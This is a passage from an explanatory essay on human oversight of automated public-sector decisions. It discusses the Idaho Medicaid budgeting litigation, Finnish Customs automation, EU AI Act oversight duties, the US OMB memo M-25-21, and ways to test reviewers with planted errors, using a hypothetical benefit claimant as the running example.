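The courts in these cases disagreed about trade secrets. Wisconsin's judges may use a score from a secret method if they know that the method is secret. Smith would let SAS keep its secrets but stop the district from using the scores to end teachers' contracts. European companies may have to show their secrets to a court or regulator. The European approach lets the court or regulator examine the method without making it public, but works only if the court or regulator has someone who understands the method.

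### Reaching someone who can change the result

A challenge can succeed only if the reviewer is allowed to accept the person's argument. In Idaho, software limited what Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, would pay each year for the care of adults with developmental disabilities living at home or in the community. An assessor interviewed each person and filled in a form, and the software adjusted a standard sum according to the answers. For one woman, it started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation.

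The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes what happened when someone appealed the state's rejection of part of their care plan. The hearing officer could send the case back to the official who had decided it, but could not change the budget or approve the rejected care. Programme managers could raise a budget in an informal review, but only if the person needed more for their "health and safety".

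These limits mattered because the software was unreliable. The state had tried to build it from 3,512 people's records, but so many were wrong or incomplete that it could use only 733. It knew it should recalibrate the software every year but had not done so. It had also never checked how many people received too little. The ACLU of Idaho, a civil liberties organisation, represented the participants. Its *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans* reports that the judge, Lynn Winmill, held that the state "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights" and ordered regular testing and updating of the system and the use of good data.

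If the software only advises Pike's office, a manager who believes her payslips can grant her claim. If the result is binding, her chances depend on who made the latest-month income rule. A tribunal may reject the rule if the office chose it, but will usually have to apply it if parliament put it in the statute.

Under supervision, someone can stop the refusal before midnight, but Pike can't ask for this unless she knows the refusal is pending. The office could send her the pending result at noon, with the income figure. She knows about the late wages, so she is much more likely than the supervisor to notice the mistake.

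In Britain, the safeguards for significant decisions made by software alone are that the person is given information about the decision and can make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. In its draft guidance, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) treats this information separately from what organisations must tell people in general and what people can request, which suggests that a notice on the deciding office's website would not be enough.

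The British safeguards still leave Pike to do most of the work of challenging the refusal, and she can use them only after it is made, when her rent may already be due. Human intervention is of little use if the person who intervenes has to apply the latest-month rule again.

At Finnish Customs, software generally decides a case only if it accepts what the customer has declared. Otherwise, an official hears the customer and decides. In 2022, Customs made about 3.76 million decisions, 96% of them automatically. Since January 2024, software has also been able to grant a request for review that contains a new claim or new evidence, but only an official may refuse such a request or grant something different from what the customer asked for. There are a few exceptions to these limits, such as that software may reject a request to cancel an import declaration before clearance.

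The benefit office could adopt a similar rule. If Pike sent in her payslips with a request for review, software could calculate her average income and either grant the claim or pass it to an official. People with clear evidence would get their money quickly, and nobody would be refused twice by the same program. The main risk is that software will approve invalid claims, which the people who benefit are unlikely to report. Finnish Customs also sends some cases to officials at random, which can catch such errors.

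### How many people complain?

All of these reviews mainly help people who ask for them. Researchers quoted in the University of Helsinki's *Digital administration turns citizens into quality controllers* warn that agencies rely on complaints to find faults in their systems. People who do not understand a decision may not know they have reason to complain, and they may be less willing to complain if they assume computers are objective. If this is right, a supervised or binding system could receive fewer complaints than a caseworker who made the same mistakes.

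The Idaho case shows how misleading the success rate of complaints can be. State staff once reconsidered some of the software's budgets and raised 62% of them, yet officials estimated that only 10% to 15% of all budgets were too low. Both figures could be right because of a *selection effect*. As in Australian aged care, people with a wrong result have more reason to ask for a review.

Suppose that 150 of 1,000 people have a budget that is too low, and that reviewers raise exactly those budgets when asked:

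| | Budget too low | Budget adequate | Share of reviews that succeed | Low budgets nobody reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many people ask | 90 of 150 ask | 55 of 850 ask | 62% | 60 |
| Few people ask | 18 of 150 ask | 11 of 850 ask | 62% | 132 |

The success rate is the same in both rows, but more than twice as many people keep a wrong budget in the second. In both, someone whose budget is too low is about nine times as likely to ask as someone whose budget is adequate. That is plausible, but so is the simpler explanation that far more than 15% of Idaho's budgets were too low. The 15% was the officials' estimate, and the state had never checked it.

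A low success rate would be just as hard to interpret, because it might mean that the software was usually right or that reviewers, like Idaho's hearing officers, had little power to correct it. Only an audit of unchallenged decisions could show how many errors drew no complaint.

### What does winning change?

The Houston teachers had sued to stop the district from using the scores, not for damages. The district settled in October 2017, a few months after Smith's ruling. Loewus (2017) reports in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores* that the district agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of "unverifiable" scores and to pay $237,000 in legal fees. The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016. The American Federation of Teachers, the national union, said that the settlement in practice ended such dismissals in Houston, because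 the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standards.

In Idaho, the court gave people relief before its final ruling. An early order restored the budgets that the state had cut in July 2011 and blocked further cuts until the state explained them properly. For someone in Pike's position, a similar order could matter more than winning a year later, because she has to pay rent every month.

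The longer-term changes have been slow. Under a 2016 settlement, participants can copy the assessor's scoring records and should receive clearer budget notices, according to National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*. The state also agreed to build a new system, but ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a page updated in November 2025, reports that the state had still not introduced a fair one. In 2024 the court appointed a special master, an outside expert who helps carry out its orders, to speed up the work.

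By March 2016 the participants' lawyers had earned interim fees of about $400,000, which the court ordered the state to pay. Few people could risk that much over one person's care budget, let alone help with rent. The case was practical because the same software set everyone's budget, so 16 people could represent all of the roughly 3,600 participants.

Even so, an agency that loses one case may correct only that case. If Pike wins, the office could pay her, keep the latest-month rule and wrongly refuse another seven late-paid people the next day. A law could instead require the office, after a successful challenge, to change the rule and pay everyone else it had wrongly refused, including people who never knew they had grounds for a challenge. The people it wrongly refused are easiest to find when one formula decided every claim, as with Robodebt's debts.

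## What makes human oversight more than nominal?

Few people challenge a wrong decision, so much depends on whether an official catches the mistake first. Many policies assume that the official will. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other texts that call for human oversight. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stress that officials must keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

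### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green argues that people cannot do what these policies require of them. Under the seven stricter documents, reviewers should be able to reject an output, understand the system and weigh all the relevant information. But officials who can reject outputs often reject the wrong ones, as most of the bail judges did. Automation bias persists after training, even when people are explicitly told to check the system's output.

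Explanations can also backfire. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients. They chose less accurately when the software gave them a wrong recommendation with a simple explanation.

Green also claims that requiring oversight makes flawed systems look safe and moves the blame to junior staff. In Detroit, for example, police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief and the companies behind the software blamed the investigators, and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the chief and the vendors should have had to answer for using it at all.

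An agency can also praise its software while playing down the software's influence on decisions. Austria's employment service promoted an algorithm for assessing job seekers as objective and precise, but called it a mere "second opinion" when people raised concerns.

The claim that people cannot oversee software is strongest for predictions. A judge who doubts a risk score has to predict better than a tool the court adopted because it predicts better than judges. Joan Pike's caseworker has an easier task, because Pike's payslips show what she earned each month. Green acknowledges that call workers in Allegheny County overrode many wrong scores. The evidence therefore doesn't rule out useful review, but an agency that relies on review should have to show that it works.

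### Evidence and approval before launch

Green would make agencies meet that burden before they use a system for important decisions. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all. Some uses would be off limits however accurate the software was, and Green includes police facial recognition among them. For other uses, the answer would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

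| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly people, with the algorithm only if research shows a benefit | People alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly the algorithm | Mainly people, with the algorithm only if research shows a benefit |

"Trustworthy" here means that open and rigorous tests have shown the algorithm to be accurate and fair enough for the stakes. A test on last year's claims that included people with late wages would have shown that the income rule at Pike's benefit office refuses some people who are entitled to help. The office therefore probably doesn't belong in the bottom left cell, even though applying its rule requires no judgment.

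If the agency wants people and software to work together, it must also show that the combination works. Green suggests laboratory experiments with members of the public, because these are quick and cheap, followed by experiments with the officials who will use the system. The agency would also need a plan to monitor how officials use the software after launch, since this may change.

The agency would then publish its case and wait for approval from the public or an elected body. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to get the city council's approval before using surveillance technology. For state and federal agencies, Green proposes the notice-and-comment procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule and has to respond to public comments.

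This would put the agency's leaders on record before anything went wrong, much as Finland's published introduction decisions do. It would also be slow, and a small council might not have the staff to run experiments. A vote also doesn't guarantee fairness to people who need benefits, because they are usually a minority. Australia's parliament, for example, approved automated discretion in disability support after hearing the objections. The agency would still need evidence from the first stage to establish whether the system works, since democratic approval only establishes who chose it.

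### Designing for reviewers who may fail

Johann Laux, a legal scholar at Oxford, proposes in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that institutions should plan for overseers who are incompetent or have the wrong motives. The idea comes from democratic theory. Citizens can reasonably trust a government partly because elections and courts do not depend on its leaders being good people. The EDPS summarises Laux's six principles:

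- *Justification*: the organisation reports why it needs the system and what it expects from it.
- *Periodic mandates*: overseers serve for limited terms or rotate.
- *Collective decisions*: several people or bodies take part in oversight.
- *Limited competence*: each body has a narrow task, so none controls everything.
- *Accountability in law*: people can challenge the organisation in court.
- *Transparency*: the organisation discloses how oversight works and the results of any tests of it.

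Laux and Green both want justification and evidence, but Laux pays more attention to the overseers. In Pike's office, a manager whose bonus depends on clearing the queue should not also decide whether the officers are checking claims properly. An outside auditor could do that, and the office could replace the auditor every few years to keep the auditor from growing too close to the staff.

These safeguards have drawbacks. An auditor who leaves after three years takes their knowledge of school payrolls with them. A panel may be no more competent than one person, and if all its members read the same misleading summary, they will probably make the same mistake.

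### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act divides oversight between *providers*, who develop AI systems, and *deployers*, who use them. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. The latest-month rule falls outside the Act, but these duties could apply if the office used machine learning to score claims for eligibility.

Providers must build systems that people can oversee effectively. According to the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the design must enable overseers to:

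- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule if they consider it disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum, which include some of the uses in which a false match could do the most harm.

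Deployers must assign people to oversee the system. The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists "competence, training and authority" and support among overseers' needs. It does not mention time per case, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A deployer must also monitor the system, suspend it if it may pose certain risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, and tell people when it uses a listed high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. It must keep the system's logs for at least six months. A benefit office should keep them longer, because an appeal can easily take more time than that to reach a tribunal.

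Article 27 requires public bodies and private providers of public services to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use most listed high-risk systems. The law firm Taylor Wessing says the assessment covers how and how often they will use the system, whom it will affect, the risks, the human oversight measures and what they will do if a risk materialises. This resembles the first stage of Green's proposal. But they can describe their oversight measures without testing them, and no elected body has to approve the assessment.

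None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include decisions about benefits. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Lawmakers said they delayed the duties because technical standards and national supervision were running late.

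If a system for public authorities is already in use before December 2027 and its design does not change significantly, its provider and deployer have until 2 August 2030 to comply. A benefit office that introduced a scoring model in November 2027 could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before these duties applied.

### Why the duty on automation bias is hard to enforce

Article 14 of the AI Act is apparently the first provision in EU law to name a cognitive bias, automation bias, according to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025). The paper points out that Article 14 makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of the bias, although the deployer controls many of its causes. A provider can improve the screen and the instructions, but it cannot hire more officers or stop a manager from setting targets that leave no time to check. Laux and Ruschemeier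 argue that deployers should share the duty because they have to supply suitable training and support, but the text on deployers doesn't mention the bias.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider cannot meet Article 14 just by putting a warning in the manual, because the article requires oversight to be effective. A warning alone may also do little, since studies Green cites found that even training does not eliminate automation bias.

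A regulator would struggle to prove that an officer approved the refusal of Pike's claim because of automation bias. The officer's awareness of the bias is a state of mind, and one wrong approval could also result from tiredness, a misread payslip or a reasonable judgement. Psychologists normally detect the bias by comparing many decisions in an experiment, which would be slow and expensive to recreate for a court. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that courts will have to rely on experts who review the working conditions and records, including how quickly the officer approved each decision.

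Sometimes nobody can say what an unbiased reviewer would have decided. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring tool whose provider promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest group's. The tool selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the tool has missed its target, but selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. An overseer who accepts the list may be deferring to the tool or may have sensibly decided that such a small difference means little. EU discrimination law sets no fixed percentage that would settle the matter.

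The duty could also lead people to reject correct outputs. A provider that fears a fine for automation bias might design its product to make people reject more outputs overall. The extra errors would then harm the office and its claimants.

### The American rules for high-impact uses

In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets rules for US federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI. This is AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects on matters such as people's rights, safety or access to public services. A use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees it. An agency therefore cannot escape the rules just by adding a nominal reviewer, which is a clear advantage over laws that apply only to solely automated decisions.

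The memorandum gave agencies a year to adopt minimum practices. They had to test each system before using it, assess its likely impact, monitor it and train the people who operated it. They also had to provide suitable human oversight, a fail-safe where practicable, and timely human review for people who wanted to appeal. An agency had to stop using a system that did not comply, but its chief AI officer could waive a requirement, for example if meeting it would seriously impede critical work.

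OMB can rewrite these rules without a vote in Congress. The 2025 memorandum replaced one the Biden administration had issued a year earlier, so anyone relying on it should check whether OMB has since changed or replaced it.

### Seven conditions an office can check

Phrases like "suitable oversight" and "necessary support" leave an office to work out what its reviewers need. The conditions below are specific enough to check:

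| Condition | A useful check |
|---|---|
| Authority to override | Can an officer change a test result without asking a manager? |
| Independent information | Can the officer open the payslips, or only the software's summary? |
| Training | Has the officer practised on this system's past mistakes? |
| Time per case | How long does a proper check take, and do the staffing plans allow for it? |
| Freedom from penalty | Do targets and appraisals treat a justified override as well as an approval? |
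| Logged reasons | Does the log explain approvals as well as overrides? |
| A named person who can halt the system | Has that person stopped it in a drill? |

An office that meets only some of these conditions may still have nominal review. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers had the authority to change the category, but the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports that they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override the algorithm. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

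Simple arithmetic shows whether the time condition is met. If a proper check takes ten minutes, an officer who works seven hours can check 42 claims a day, so checking 900 claims in a day takes 22 officers. An office that assigns only two has already decided not to check most claims properly.

Logging can discourage overrides. If officers must write a paragraph to disagree with the AI but can agree with one click, a tired officer has a reason to agree. The office could instead ask for a short reason in every case, or only for overrides and a random sample of approvals.

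The person who can halt the system needs a plan for the claims that are waiting, including who will process urgent ones by hand.

An auditor could confirm many of these conditions from documents, but that would not show whether officers notice errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts checklists of such conditions with studies of how well overseers detect and correct bad outputs. Checklists take little time or money, but an office can meet every item and still have ineffective reviewers. Studies provide direct evidence but need time and expertise, and their results may not apply to another office. Langer and colleagues suggest using a study when a checklist leaves the answer unclear. An office that makes thousands of important decisions should probably test its reviewers in any case, because the test can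 be fairly simple.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

Airport security tests screeners with software called Threat Image Projection, which occasionally adds a fictional weapon to an X-ray image and then shows the screener whether they caught it. A benefit office could test its officers in a similar way by adding fictional claims with known errors to their queue. Officers should know that the office runs such tests but should not be able to tell which claims are fictional, and the software must prevent those claims from leading to real payments or letters.

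Suppose the office plants 50 wrong refusals over ten working days, five among each day's 900 claims. If the officers correct 30 of them, the detection rate is 60%. The office should count an error as caught only if the officer changes the result, because an officer who notices a mistake but has no power to correct it does not help the claimant.

With a sample of 50 planted errors, the standard error is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 / 50, or about 0.07. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives a margin of about 14 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 46% to 74%. The office cannot tell from this test whether its officers catch just under half of such errors or nearly three-quarters. Planting 200 errors would halve the margin.

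Even this interval is too narrow if the officers differ greatly in skill, because 50 errors shared among five officers are not 50 independent tests. The office also has to count how many correct refusals the officers overturn, because an officer who rejected every draft would catch all 50 errors but be useless as a reviewer.

The choice of errors matters as much as their number. Suppose 40 of the 50 are wrong sums or misread names and the other ten are claims with late wages like Pike's:

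| Type of error | Planted | Caught | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong sums and names | 40 | 29 | 73% |
| Late wages | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| All | 50 | 30 | 60% |

The overall rate of 60% is a poor measure of the protection Pike would get. If the office had planted only wrong sums and names, it would not have found the problem. Test designers should therefore study past complaints and successful appeals, and ask claimants' advisers which mistakes they see most often. They could also put identical errors in the files of cleaners and office workers to see whether officers check both groups' files equally carefully.

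Planted errors cannot reveal a type of mistake that nobody has thought of, so the office still needs to audit a random sample of real claims. It should also repeat the test when the software or the staff change. Officers need to hear which errors they missed, but punishing them over a few results would encourage them to look for test claims instead of real mistakes.

### What detection rate would be good enough?

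No single catch rate is right for every office. If the software makes 200 mistakes in 10,000 decisions, officers who catch 60% of them leave 80 people with a wrong decision. Given the uncertainty in the test, that number could be from about 52 to 108. The review is still worth having if it corrects 120 mistakes without creating many new ones.

Using the review to justify the launch of the software requires more. The office first has to decide how many wrong decisions it would accept after review. If *e* is the software's error rate and *t* is the highest acceptable rate, the officers must catch at least 1 − *t*/*e* of the errors, assuming they add none of their own. Suppose the office would accept 20 wrong decisions in 10,000:

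| Software's mistakes per 10,000 | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|
| 200 | 90% |
| 100 | 80% |
| 50 | 60% |
| 20 or fewer | No review needed to meet the limit |

A detection rate of 60% is clearly too low in a test with 200 mistakes. In a test with 50, it is just enough, but the office still could not rely on the result, because the true rate might be as low as 46%. A cautious office would require the lower end of the interval to meet the target. By that standard, a test with 50 mistakes is poorly suited to high targets, because even officers who caught 49 of them would not quite have shown that they catch at least 90%.

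The table also supports Green's argument that an agency should fix poor software instead of relying on people to correct it. Reducing mistakes from 200 to 50 lowers the required detection rate from 90% to 60%. But the officers might miss a larger share of errors once errors became rarer, so the office would have to test them again.

The acceptable number of errors should depend on the harm. Twenty people who each receive 5 too little are harmed far less than 20 who lose their homes. The office could set a separate limit for wrong refusals, publish it and let elected politicians debate it. If the officers cannot meet the limit, the office should improve the software, give the officers more time, or have people decide those claims from the original documents.

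### What another layer adds

Adding a second reviewer seems an obvious way to catch more errors. If each reviewer independently catches 60% of errors, 16% (0.4 × 0.4) get past both, so together they catch 84%.

Reviewers are rarely so independent, because some errors are hard for everyone to catch. In the planted-error test, officers caught 73% of the ordinary errors but only 10% of those caused by late wages. If a second officer had the same strengths and weaknesses, the pair would catch about 92% of the ordinary errors and 19% of the late-wage errors. They would catch 78% of all errors, but most people in Pike's position would still get a wrong refusal.

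A different kind of check could help her much more. The software could hold back any refusal that followed a month without pay. If officers then corrected 90% of the late-wage errors this exposed, the check and one ordinary reviewer would together catch 91% of the late-wage errors and about 76% of all the planted errors, almost as many as two reviewers would. Officers would have to recheck only the claims the software held back.

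The way two people share the work also matters. The EDPS distinguishes a sequence, in which the second person reviews the first person's decision, from a parallel design, in which each decides without seeing the other's answer. A sequence is simpler, but the second officer may trust the first, and the first may be less careful because someone else will check. In a parallel design, the office can send disagreements to a third person. This costs more, so it makes most sense for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as ending someone's rent support.

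The office should test the whole process, because officers may behave differently once they know about the other checks. It can plant errors at the start and count how many remain when a letter would go out. If two officers who each caught 60% of the errors alone catch only 65% together, the second officer's time would probably be better spent phoning claimants whose payslips do not match the software's figure.
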